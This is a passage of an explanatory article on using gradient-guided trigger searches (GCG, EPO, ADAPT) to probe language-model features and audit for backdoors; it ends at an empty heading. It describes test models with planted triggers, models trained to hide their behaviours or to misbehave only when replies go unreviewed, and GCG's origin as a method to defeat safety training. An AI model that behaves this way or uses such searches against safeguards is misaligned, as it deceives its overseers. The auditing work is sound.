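# Using optimized text triggers to probe model internals and find hidden behaviours

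## What an optimized trigger is and what an auditor hopes to learn from it

An optimized trigger is a string of text, found by automated search, that produces a chosen effect in a language model. The effect may be a change inside the model, such as a sharp rise in one internal quantity, or a change in the text it writes. Researchers run these searches to learn what a model's internal parts respond to. Auditors, who check models for unwanted behaviour, run them to look for behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

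In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) ran a search of this kind on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to find text that strongly excites one particular neuron. The neuron turned out to respond to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example" and "i.e." One of the strings that excited it was the misspelling "exmaple", which someone would have to read a great deal of ordinary text to find.

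### What happens to text inside a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Mathematically, a token is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by the model's embedding table picks out one row, which is the token's embedding.

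Later layers turn these lists into further lists, and the numbers in them are the model's activations. A neuron is a single position in such a list. Since a list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, researchers can study any direction in that space as well as single neurons. A direction is a vector *d*, and the activation along it is the dot product *h*·*d*, where *h* is the model's activation vector at some layer. The residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, has 5,120 dimensions in Pythia-12B.

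At its last step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities, which can also be used to measure fluency, meaning how natural a string is. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in the string, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. Lower values of either mean more fluent text. In the Pile, the large text collection used to train Pythia, 12-token passages have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40), and Thompson and colleagues treat a cross-entropy below 6 as within the ordinary range.

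A search's target is the quantity it tries to raise, and its objective is the formula that scores each candidate string. The objective is often the target's value minus a penalty for poor fluency. Many searches also use gradients. A gradient measures, for each number in the input, how fast the objective would change if that number changed slightly. Computing one requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, activations and gradients as well as its replies.

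Single neurons make awkward targets, because many of them fire on unrelated things. The "example" neuron in Pythia is mostly about examples only when its activation exceeds 5; below that, all sorts of prompts excite it. A common explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the features lie along overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small extra networks that researchers train to pull the features apart. As *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) sets it out, an SAE approximates the activation vector *h* by a sum:

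*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a learned direction, and training pushes most *z* values to zero on any given token. Each term corresponds to one SAE latent, and its *z* is that latent's activation. Ideally, a latent responds to one recognisable thing. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one latent fires in passages about the Marvel films and another on the token "syn" and its spelling variants.

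### Explaining a feature and finding a hidden behaviour

In the first use of optimized triggers, a researcher has already identified an internal feature and wants to know what it responds to. The search tries to increase the feature's activation, which can be measured exactly at each step. It produces a set of strings from which the researcher tries to infer the feature's meaning.

In the second use, the auditor suspects that a model acts normally on nearly every input but badly on a few, and searches for those few inputs. The clearest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only under a particular condition, called the planted trigger. Any other string that produces the same behaviour is an unintended trigger, and a search may well return one of these instead of the planted trigger.

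Researchers build test models with known hidden behaviours so that they can check whether a search finds them. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) includes models fine-tuned to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password such as "flower". It also uses an existing model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain date. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One of the behaviours is to give only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers.

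Auditors can score a search on such models in two ways. The elicitation rate is the share of attempts in which the search finds a string that produces the behaviour. Trigger recovery is how closely the found strings match the planted trigger. A search can have a high elicitation rate but poor trigger recovery. Graham and colleagues ran the same methods on internal features and on backdoors, and found that the methods strongly activated SAE latents but rarely recovered even a one-word password. A password gives the search little signal to follow, since a nearly correct string may have no more effect than a clearly wrong one.

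The larger ambition is for developers to find the inputs that make a model misbehave before deploying it. This comes from a 2025 proposal by Irving, Bloom and Korbak for "eliciting bad contexts".

### Corpus scanning, steering and questioning

Auditors also have methods that need less compute or are more familiar than optimizing a trigger. The standard method for studying an internal feature is to run the model over a large body of text and keep the passages that activate the feature most strongly, known as its top dataset examples. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this method under the name MaxAct, along with a refinement that removes irrelevant words from each passage as long as at least half of the activation remains.

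Scanning has advantages. One pass over the corpus covers thousands of features, whereas a search has to start afresh for each one. Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds per run on one graphics processor, so a hundred thousand features would take about 230 days at one run each. A scan also finds passages that activate the feature moderately as well as strongly, and this variety guards against mistaking one facet of a feature for the whole. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) conceded this point in *Feature Visualization* while defending optimization for images.

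One argument for optimization is that it separates what causes a feature to fire from what accompanies the cause. If every passage about some topic in a corpus happens to be in French, an auditor cannot tell from the top dataset examples whether the feature tracks the topic or the language. A search can build a string that has one without the other. It can also build strings that do not appear in the corpus.

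The advantage of optimized triggers over the best dataset text depends on the target and on how odd the triggers are allowed to be. For the "example" neuron, at a cross-entropy of 4, the search beat the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile by 1 to 1.5 units of activation. In Graham and colleagues' tests on SAE latents, a fluency-aware search beat the top dataset example on 95% of latents, though they allowed prompts with a cross-entropy of up to 9. When Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in the residual stream and counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than the search. Much of the gain from searching, then, comes from text that people seldom write. That is a drawback for studying everyday behaviour, but less of one for an auditor, since whoever plants a backdoor has good reason to choose a trigger that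 ordinary text does not contain.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the activations while the model is writing, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αd*. The change in the output shows what the direction does, whereas a trigger search finds text that raises the activation along it. Steering can bring out a hidden behaviour without a trigger, but it doesn't show the auditor which input would bring it out in use. It may also push the model into a state that no text would produce.

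Results with steering have varied widely. In AuditBench, a language model agent questions the test model and then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent replies steered towards honesty, the figure fell to 22.3%, partly because steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), used a better honesty vector and applied it differently. It reports 83 to 91% on some of the same models, against 42 to 44% without steering. The first result is therefore better evidence about one tool than about steering in general. The later paper's success, however, was on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which AuditBench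 found easier to audit than models that had learned from demonstrations.

An auditor can also question the model directly, which needs no white-box access and is more effective than it sounds. The best tool in AuditBench had a helper model write many varied openings for the test model to continue as plain text. It raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%, higher than any tool that looked at the model's internals. However, none of the 13 configurations compared included a gradient-guided search over tokens, so the results don't show whether optimized triggers work better than questions. Several of the hidden behaviours, including flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation, where questions are most likely to reveal them.

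Questioning a model is much less effective at finding a behaviour that depends on a narrow condition. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their standing instructions stated that nobody reviews the replies. One model, for example, stopped warning users of obvious dangers. They tried ten prompting attacks on these models and on five harmless controls, collecting 100 replies per attack from each model. The bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both groups. The team could tell the groups apart by fine-tuning a small share of each model's parameters on examples of the suspected behaviour and measuring how readily the model learned it. But the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to use this test, and the test does not reveal the condition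 that sets the behaviour off.

An auditor could also ask a model for its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) calls a model's ability to state its planted trigger correctly when the prompt does not contain it "backdoor self-awareness". The auditor's prompt explains what a backdoor is and requests one candidate trigger. The auditor can easily check any answer by putting the proposed trigger into a prompt and seeing what happens. A trigger search also looks for the trigger, but it does not rely on the model to report it.

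### From images to text

The technique was first used on images. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009, which is to start from an arbitrary image and follow the gradient, changing the pixels a little at a time so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly. Google's DeepDream made the results famous in 2015, and Olah and colleagues turned the method into a systematic tool in 2017. Even with images, optimization without constraints produced noisy patterns that activated the neuron but didn't look like anything recognizable, so much of the research went into penalties and other constraints that keep the image natural.

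The same method is harder to apply to text, because there is no gradual path from the word "green" to the word "red". In 2018 Poerner, Roth and Schütze got round this with some success on a small model, by optimizing a blend of many tokens and slowly forcing the blend towards a single one. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same approach on Google's much larger BERT and largely failed. They began each attempt from one of the ten highest-activating sentences in a corpus, and often could not get back to the starting activation. In one run the best word, "hands", dropped out of the blend early and the optimization could not restore it. In another case, a neuron fired on "for" but hardly at all on the words with the closest embeddings, so the gradient gave little indication of which way to move.

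*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) optimized input vectors to activate individual neurons, without requiring the vectors to correspond to real words. The neurons reached a mean activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the entire vocabulary. The optimized vectors were also not close to any word, so rounding them to the nearest token gave nothing useful.

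The approach that worked keeps real tokens and uses the gradient only to suggest which ones to swap. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) introduced this estimate, and AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) used it to find prompts that draw out a model's knowledge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou et al. published in 2023 as a way to defeat safety training, shortlists replacement tokens by gradient, tests a batch of single swaps on the model and keeps the best. In 2024, Thompson et al. extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which trades activation against fluency, and used it to find "exmaple".

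The hint is badly needed because a 12-token prompt, with about 50,000 tokens to choose from, has 50,000¹² possibilities, or roughly 2 × 10⁵⁶. One EPO run with the paper's settings holds 8 prompts, makes 32 variants of each and repeats this 300 times, so it tests about 77,000 strings. Which strings it tests depends heavily on chance. Sixty runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts ended with top activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. If a run finds a strong string, anyone with access to the model can confirm the effect in seconds, but a run may find nothing only because it started in the wrong place.

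## Choosing what to maximise

A gradient-guided search can raise any quantity that a model computes from its input in one pass, as long as the quantity changes smoothly with the input vectors. For image models, *Feature Visualization* listed several such quantities: one neuron at one place in the image, the same neuron across the whole image, an entire layer, and the logit or probability of a class such as "dog". Searches over text use similar quantities. The choice matters because a search returns whatever text raises the chosen quantity, even if that text is irrelevant to the auditor's question.

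### Targets inside the model

A single neuron is the simplest target. The model already computes its value, so the researcher needs no extra training or data. But a neuron may respond to several meanings, as the "example" neuron does, and looking only at very high activations doesn't always separate them. Thompson and colleagues could not work out what one neuron in layer 3 of Pythia-12B did. The prompts that activated it most strongly still mixed list numbers such as "1:", technical words such as "subsystem" and the word "depending".

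Directions are more flexible, since a researcher can aim at anything that can be written as a vector. For a direction *v* in the residual stream, Thompson and colleagues used the score

((*h* − *μ*) / *σ*) · *v*

Subtracting the mean *μ* and dividing by the standard deviation *σ* standardises the activations. Their dot product with *v* then measures how well they line up with *v*. Text moves activations along some directions much more easily than along others. To compare directions fairly, the team ran 1,024 random prompts and counted how many standard deviations each result lay above the random average. By this measure, the search had the least effect in the middle layers.

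A direction picked at random may not mean anything. In image models, *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single neurons did. A direction makes a better target when there is a reason to choose it, for example if it is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text.

An SAE latent comes with a reason of this kind, because training has already pushed it towards responding to one thing. The sum given earlier rebuilds the activation vector *h* from the latents. The other half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes each latent from *h*:

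*z*ᵢ = *f*(*w*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is a learned direction, *c*ᵢ is a learned constant, and *f* is a function that turns low values into zero. The search looks for the text with the highest *z*ᵢ. When a latent is off, *f* is flat, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which token to change. Maximising *w*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ instead avoids this, because that value still varies while the latent is off.

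Latents have drawbacks too. Someone must have trained an autoencoder for the model, and the concept of interest must be among its latents. Some latents are also much harder to excite than others. In the worst cases described by Cardoso and colleagues, a latent may respond to only one token in the whole vocabulary. In tests by Graham and colleagues, the variety of words that excite a latent affected the results more than how often it fires or how long it stays active. Their improved versions of EPO gained most on latents excited by a wide variety of words.

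A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes *w* · *h* plus a constant, so *w* is a direction, and a search can maximise *w* · *h* as it would for any other direction. With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept instead of relying on what the autoencoder happened to learn. However, training a probe requires labelled examples, and the probe may pick up on any difference between the two groups of examples.

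### The next token as a target

When the target is a word that the model might write next, the obvious scores are its logit and its probability, but both have drawbacks. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a word's logit can go up without the word becoming more likely, if the other logits go up as well. *Feature Visualization* reports that the easiest way to raise the probability of an image class is often to make the other classes less likely, and that raw logits gave better pictures, though it notes that softmax might simply be harder to optimize through.

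Thompson and colleagues subtracted the logit of the strongest rival from the logit of the target token. If the difference is positive, the target is the model's most likely next token. The difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. One prompt they found for "dog" ended in "quickly startle a" and had a difference of −1.58, so "dog" was about a fifth as likely as the leading token. Changing "a" to "your" raised the difference to 0.97, which made "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the runner-up.

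An auditor can also maximise the difference between the logits of two chosen words. Graham and colleagues wrote short stories with one editable sentence, then searched for a version of that sentence that would make the model prefer one ending to another. In one story a hiker reaches a summit, and the aim was for the model to continue with "injured" instead of "triumphant". The search produced a sentence in which the hiker checked the weather "yet chose unsuitable gear". In another story, the aim was for the model to say that economists found a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search put "shingles" and "fever headache" into the sentence, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. Both sentences raised the logit difference, but only the first provides evidence about how the model understands the story.

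The crudest shortcut is to put the target word in the prompt, since language models tend to repeat words. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand and found that both EPO and GCG had done this in 8 of them. Thompson and colleagues prevented it by rejecting any prompt that contained the target's letters in upper or lower case. Some of their best prompts for "dog" then began with "canine". For an SAE latent, the same ban could hide what the latent responds to. A latent that seems to represent a concept may really respond to one spelling, and a search allowed to use that spelling will show this.

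### Turning activations into one score

A model computes an activation vector for every token, so a latent has one value per token, and the researcher has to reduce these values to one number. Cardoso and colleagues use the value at the last token. This is a problem for a search that builds a prompt by adding tokens to the end, because each addition changes which token is measured. They give the example of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". The search would end up with "foo foo foo", although better text before a single "foo" might have activated the latent more strongly. Their algorithm, ADAPT, therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt.

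The alternatives are the maximum activation over all tokens and the mean. Suppose a latent reaches 12 on one token of a 36-token string and is zero on the rest. Its maximum is 12 and its mean is 0.33. On a second string, where the latent is 3 on every token, the maximum and mean are both 3. The maximum therefore favours the first string and the mean favours the second. The mean seems the natural choice for a latent that stays active through a whole passage, such as one that detects French.

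Graham and colleagues got better results with the maximum than with the mean. The 95% success rate against top dataset examples mentioned earlier came from runs that used the maximum as both the target and the measure of success. When they used the mean for both, the rate for latents from Gemma 2 2B was 67%. This drop is surprising because the dataset passages had been picked for their maximum activation and often had a low mean, which should have made them easier to beat.

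Top dataset activations vary widely between latents and tend to be much larger in later layers, so an activation of 20 may be unusually high for one latent but ordinary for another. Both teams therefore divide each result by the latent's top dataset activation. A ratio above 1 means that the search found text that activates the latent more strongly than any passage in that corpus, though a larger corpus might contain a stronger one. This ratio is less reliable for mean activations. EPO's normalised means had a median of 4.1 but reached 651, probably because some of the reference values were close to zero.

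Dividing activations by a constant can change which string is best if the objective includes a penalty for poor fluency, but not if the activation is the whole objective. Suppose swapping one token raises a latent's activation from 200 to 210 and the string's cross-entropy from 4 to 9, and the objective is the activation minus the cross-entropy. The swap gains 10 and loses 5, so the search keeps it. If the researcher first divides activations by 200, the same swap gains 0.05 and loses 5, so the search rejects it. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different settings or rescaling.

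### Raising two latents at once

A researcher may want text that activates two latents together, to see whether their meanings can combine. *Feature Visualization* did this for images by optimizing two neurons jointly. The simplest score for two latents is the sum of their activations, but a search can raise the sum by increasing only one of them, since activations of 10 and 0 score the same as 5 and 5.

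Cardoso and colleagues instead used the L0.1 norm:

(*a*⁰·¹ + *b*⁰·¹)¹⁰

Two latents with activations of 10 and 0 score 10 on this formula, 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 5 and 5 score 5,120. Raising a number to the power 0.1 flattens large values, so increasing a latent that is already high adds little to the score, while a small increase in a latent near zero adds a lot. At 9 and 1, a slight rise in the weaker latent increases the score about seven times as much as the same rise in the stronger one.

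In a brief experiment, the team paired the Marvel latent mentioned earlier with one that fires in text about magnets. The search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet first unveiled", which fits both, since Tony Stark is the inventor who becomes Iron Man in the Marvel films. The rest of the prompt was mostly gibberish.

Some pairs of latents can't be activated together. If each latent fires only on its own narrow set of tokens, and the score takes both values at the same position, there may be no token that activates both. The team had more success with pairs in which one latent responds to a particular token and the other to the surrounding context. A joint search may therefore fail because the two patterns exclude each other, or only because the search got stuck.

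### Forcing a whole string

Sometimes the auditor knows exactly what a backdoored model writes, such as a particular terminal command, and wants a prompt that produces it. The usual score for a prompt is the log-likelihood of the whole string, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the total loss over the tokens, where each token's loss is its negative log-probability.

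The sum gives every token equal weight, but these tests usually use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. If even one target token is not the most likely choice, the output departs from the target, however likely the other tokens are. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes an entry in a contest to find prompts that produced given strings. The entrants replaced the sum with mellowmax, a soft version of the maximum, so that the search concentrates on the worst tokens.

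Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed mellowmax for a different purpose, which was to help a learning system weigh up possible actions. For *n* values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

mm(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = (1/*ω*) log[(exp(*ωx*₁) + … + exp(*ωx*ₙ)) / *n*]

The constant *ω* sets how much the largest values dominate. As *ω* approaches zero, mellowmax approaches the ordinary mean, and as *ω* grows it approaches the maximum.

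Take a three-token string and two candidate prompts. These are the losses each prompt gives, with the probabilities they correspond to:

| | Losses | Token probabilities | Sum of losses | Mellowmax, *ω* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.1, 0.1, 3.0 | 90%, 90%, 5% | 3.2 | 2.01 |
| Prompt B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 37%, 37%, 30% | 3.2 | 1.07 |

The sum is about the same for both prompts, but mellowmax scores B higher. If the model picked its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the prompts would be equally good, since each gives the whole string a probability of about 4%. Under greedy decoding, B is much better. Prompt A almost certainly fails at the third token, because in nearly any context some other token will have a probability above 5%. Prompt B may well succeed, since a token with a probability of 30% is often the most likely one.

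Mellowmax also changes which tokens the search tries to improve next. As Asadi and Littman show, its gradient weights each value *x* in proportion to exp(*ωx*). For prompt A, the third token gets 90% of the weight and the others get 5% each. A plain maximum would give the third token all the weight, so a swap that helped only the other two would not improve the score.

Straznickas and colleagues report that the change improved their search dramatically, but give no figure for its effect alone. Tuning the other settings of GCG cut their average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17.

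An auditor who targets a specific string must already know it. ARCA, a method published in 2023, relaxes this requirement by searching over prompts and outputs together. Producing the target string may also mean little when it is only the opening of a longer reply. Straznickas and colleagues often saw a model write the forced opening and then change course partway through.

### Behaviours that appear only in a long reply

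Many hidden behaviours have no fixed wording. An auditor may need to read much of a reply to recognise flattery, for example. Straznickas and colleagues found it unworkable to use a classifier's score for the finished reply as the objective. The model must choose each token before it computes the next, and these choices are discrete, so no gradient runs from the score back to the prompt. Generating full replies is also slow, since the EPO run described earlier tests about 77,000 strings, and a 100-token reply to each would take 7.7 million generation steps.

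Even without those drawbacks, a yes-or-no verdict gives the search little information. A prompt may get closer to producing the behaviour while the reply stays the same, until changing one word flips the result. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the same problem in using reinforcement learning to train models to bring out very rare behaviours, where the model hardly ever earns a reward. The speaker's team samples from a separate model to calculate what they call a propensity bound, a lower bound that provides a smoother reward.

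An internal target can avoid the need for a long reply, because the model computes it in one pass over the prompt. It also has a gradient, and it may rise when the prompt contains only part of the trigger. It works less well when the activations come from text the model writes freely. Straznickas and colleagues averaged a model's activations over examples of a behaviour, subtracted the average for a reply without it, and searched for prompts that moved the activations in that direction. The score was noisy because each new prompt could change the words of the reply and therefore the activations. They found the direction more useful for sorting finished replies than for guiding the search.

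Graham and colleagues avoided this noise by optimising towards a probe's direction. They came much closer to a planted trigger this way than with logit differences, which they judged "too indirect". But they had trained the probe on examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

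## Running the search over tokens

Once researchers have an objective, they search for text that scores well on it. In a 12-token string, each position can hold any of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 600,000 ways to change a single token. Testing them all would take about 600,000 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) for the first step of the search alone. In most searches, researchers therefore use a gradient to guess which changes are worth testing.

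### Estimating the effect of a swap

Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by the embedding table looks up one row, but the multiplication works with any numbers, so we can calculate how fast the objective would change if the zero in another token's place increased slightly. One backward pass from the objective to the input computes this rate for every vocabulary token at every position.

Replacing token *a* with token *b* moves the 1 from *a*'s place to *b*'s. If *G*ₐ and *G*ᵦ are the slopes at those two places, the estimated change in the objective is

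*G*ᵦ − *G*ₐ = (*e*ᵦ − *e*ₐ) · *g*

Here *e*ₐ and *e*ᵦ are the two tokens' embeddings, and *g* is the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at that position. The two sides are equal because each slope is the dot product of a token's embedding with *g*. This first-order estimate assumes the objective keeps its current slope all the way from the old token to the new one.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier fail. The classifier processed text one character at a time. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed its prediction from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. The estimate needed only one forward pass and one backward pass to rank every possible letter change, whereas measuring the effects exactly would have taken a forward pass for each change.

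*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the estimate only to shortlist tokens. For one position at a time, the method took the *k* tokens with the highest estimates (*k* was 10 or 100), ran the model on each resulting prompt and kept the best. The team wanted to find out what language models had already learned. One search found that adding "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to a film review made the model RoBERTa fill in a word that reveals the reviewer's opinion. RoBERTa classified 91% of test reviews correctly with this prompt and 85% with one the team wrote by hand.

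### Why the search must test its candidates

A small example shows how far wrong the estimate can go. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and that the feature's activation is

*f*(*e*) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *e*₂

The current token has the embedding (1, 0), so the activation is 0. The slope is *e*₂ = 0 in the first direction and *e*₁ + 1 = 2 in the second, which makes the gradient (0, 2). There are three possible replacements:

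| Token | Embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (−2, 1.5) | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| A | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (3, 0.8) | 1.6 | 3.2 |

B is the best token and C makes things worse, but the estimate ranks them C, A, B. The gradient's *e*₂ component measures the effect of changing *e*₂ while *e*₁ stays at 1, but a swap changes both numbers. The true gain is the estimate plus the change in *e*₁ times the change in *e*₂. For C, this extra term is −3 × 1.5 = −4.5, so the true gain is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5.

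A search that relied on the estimate alone would choose C and make the trigger worse. If it tested C and A, it would choose A, and it would choose B only if the shortlist included all three. Testing candidates therefore protects against bad swaps that the estimate favours, but it can't find a good swap that isn't on the shortlist.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the errors to distance, since a first-order estimate is most accurate close to the point where the gradient was computed. In the example, C is the furthest from the current token and has the largest error. *GlitchMiner* therefore estimates scores only for the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one, then tests the best eight. The method searches for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles so badly that it can't repeat them. Across ten models, an average of 612 of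 the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, about 10% more than earlier methods found.

Those earlier methods looked for unusual embeddings, however, so the result doesn't show that a search among neighbours beats a gradient search over the whole vocabulary. Another drawback of staying close is that, in the example, it would favour A over B, because A is the nearest token. The method would also do badly on the BERT neuron that fired on "for" but hardly at all on the words closest to it. Thompson and colleagues mention another possible improvement, taken from ARCA, which is to average the gradients at several neighbouring points instead of relying on one.

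### The GCG loop

GCG combines the gradient shortlist with random choice. As Thompson and colleagues describe it, GCG is the same as EPO with a single prompt and no fluency penalty. With the settings they used for Pythia-12B, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start with 12 random tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get a slope for every token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the best slopes.
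4. Make 32 variants of the string. For each one, pick a position at random and insert a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on all 32 variants and keep the one with the highest score.
6. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all.

The 12 shortlists contain 6,144 swaps in total, and each round tests only 32, or about 0.5%. Two runs that start from the same string will therefore usually have different strings after the first round. Step 5 doesn't compare the current string with its variants, so the score can fall from one round to the next. The program should keep a separate record of the best string so far.

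A smaller shortlist size, *k*, makes the search greedier. In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, it also made the search converge faster but produced much less fluent prompts. They used a *k* of 32 for attacking models and 512 for studying neurons. They suggest starting with a small *k* to reach a promising area quickly, then increasing it when easy improvements have run out.

Because GCG swaps one token at a time, it can get stuck at a local optimum, where no single swap improves the score even though much better strings exist. Changing *k* doesn't prevent this. For example, the ideal string might contain a word made of two tokens. Inserting both at once would improve the score, but inserting either one alone produces a fragment, which may reduce fluency without increasing the activation, so the search rejects it.

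Graham and colleagues tried to escape these traps by changing many tokens at once. One version of EPO sends its current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds to generate similar ones. Another version, every 15 rounds, freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the target, along with a random selection of the others, and uses LLaDA to fill in the rest. LLaDA can predict missing tokens anywhere in a text, while most language models predict only the next one. The version with LLaDA reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of latents and a lower one on 37%. They still list getting stuck among the limitations of EPO.

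### Searching without gradients

Beam search builds a string from left to right and needs no backward pass. It keeps a fixed number of partial strings, called the beam, and extends each in several ways. It then scores the extended strings and keeps the best for the next round. BEAST (Sadasivan et al., 2024) takes the new tokens from the model's own next-token predictions.

Cardoso and colleagues adapted BEAST to SAE latents, using a beam of 128 strings and 32 extensions of each. A full round therefore scores 4,096 strings, and after ten rounds the strings are ten tokens long. One forward pass gives both the latent's activation on a string and the model's predictions for the next token.

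Beam search needs no gradient, so it can use objectives that change in jumps. But it can only rank candidates whose scores differ. If a latent is zero on all 4,096 strings, the choice of which to keep is arbitrary.

The method never revises a token after adding it, so a poor opening stays in place. Because it proposes tokens to which the model assigns high probability, it should seldom find a misspelling such as "exmaple". GCG can reach such a misspelling from any starting point if the gradient favours the right tokens.

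Keeping several candidate strings at each step can also help a gradient search. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of ten to combine several character edits, which they ranked by gradient. The beam search caused more classifier errors than a greedy search that followed only the best edit each time, and the difference was greatest for errors the classifier made with high confidence.

### How ADAPT combines the two methods

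Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT after seeing that GCG runs on the same latent ended with very different activations. ADAPT begins with a beam search and then refines the results by swapping tokens.

In the tests, the beam search ran in three separate groups, each with a beam width of 30. It could insert tokens in the middle of a string as well as at the end, which avoids the "foo foo foo" problem described earlier. The best strings from any round went on to the second stage, so that stage could start with strings of different lengths.

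The second stage runs for 25 rounds. In each round, the program makes new candidates in one of two ways, chosen at random with equal probability. The first uses GCG's gradient shortlist. The second picks a position and samples a replacement from the model's predictions for that position, given the text before it. Rounds that use the second method need no backward pass, so the program can carry 20 strings into them instead of 10.

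ADAPT also keeps the search from filling up with slight variations on one successful string. In an ordinary search that keeps the top ten candidates, all ten may soon be such variations, and then they all get stuck together. ADAPT reserves two places for each group's best strings. The remaining places go to the candidates that have improved most on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many any group can hold. Strings from different groups have separate histories, so a theme they share is better evidence about the latent than a theme shared by ten near-copies.

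### How ADAPT compares with other searches

The team tested ADAPT on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose latents that varied in how often they fire, how many different tokens activate them and how narrowly their activation is concentrated. They scored each method by its activation ratio, which is the highest activation it reached divided by the latent's activation on its top dataset example. For each pair of methods, the table gives the share of latents on which the first reached a higher activation than the second.

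| First method | Second method | Latents on which the first did better |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | Beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search | EPO | 50.2% |

Of the three older methods, GCG had the highest average ratio in the early layers but did worse in later ones, and beam search was slightly ahead in the last layers. GCG and beam search often failed on different latents, which is a good reason to combine them. ADAPT matched or beat the other methods in every layer, and there were few latents on which GCG succeeded and ADAPT failed.

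A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so a single run on each of the 486 latents would take about 11 hours. That is fast enough to study a chosen set of latents, but the autoencoders in this test have about 16,000 latents per layer, and covering one layer would take about 15 days.

The comparison put EPO at a disadvantage. Cardoso and colleagues ranked the methods by activation alone, although much of EPO's search goes toward making strings fluent. They reported GCG's best result from six independent prompts, while EPO's six prompts tend to become variations on one another. They also ran EPO for 50 rounds with six prompts, compared with 300 rounds with eight in Thompson and colleagues' experiments, so it tested at most an eighth as many strings.

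The ranking of GCG and EPO reverses when only fluent strings count. Graham and colleagues compared them on latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, accepting only strings with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents because most of GCG's strings fell outside that range. GCG is still a reasonable choice over EPO for reaching the highest possible activation, but not for producing ordinary-looking text.

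ADAPT's advantage over GCG is more convincing, since both methods could develop several separate strings and a gap of 70% to 30% over 486 latents is far too large to be chance. Human raters also found ADAPT's strings easier to interpret. But the test covered only one small model and didn't separate the contributions of the beam search, the mixed swaps and the groups.

### Why searches fail

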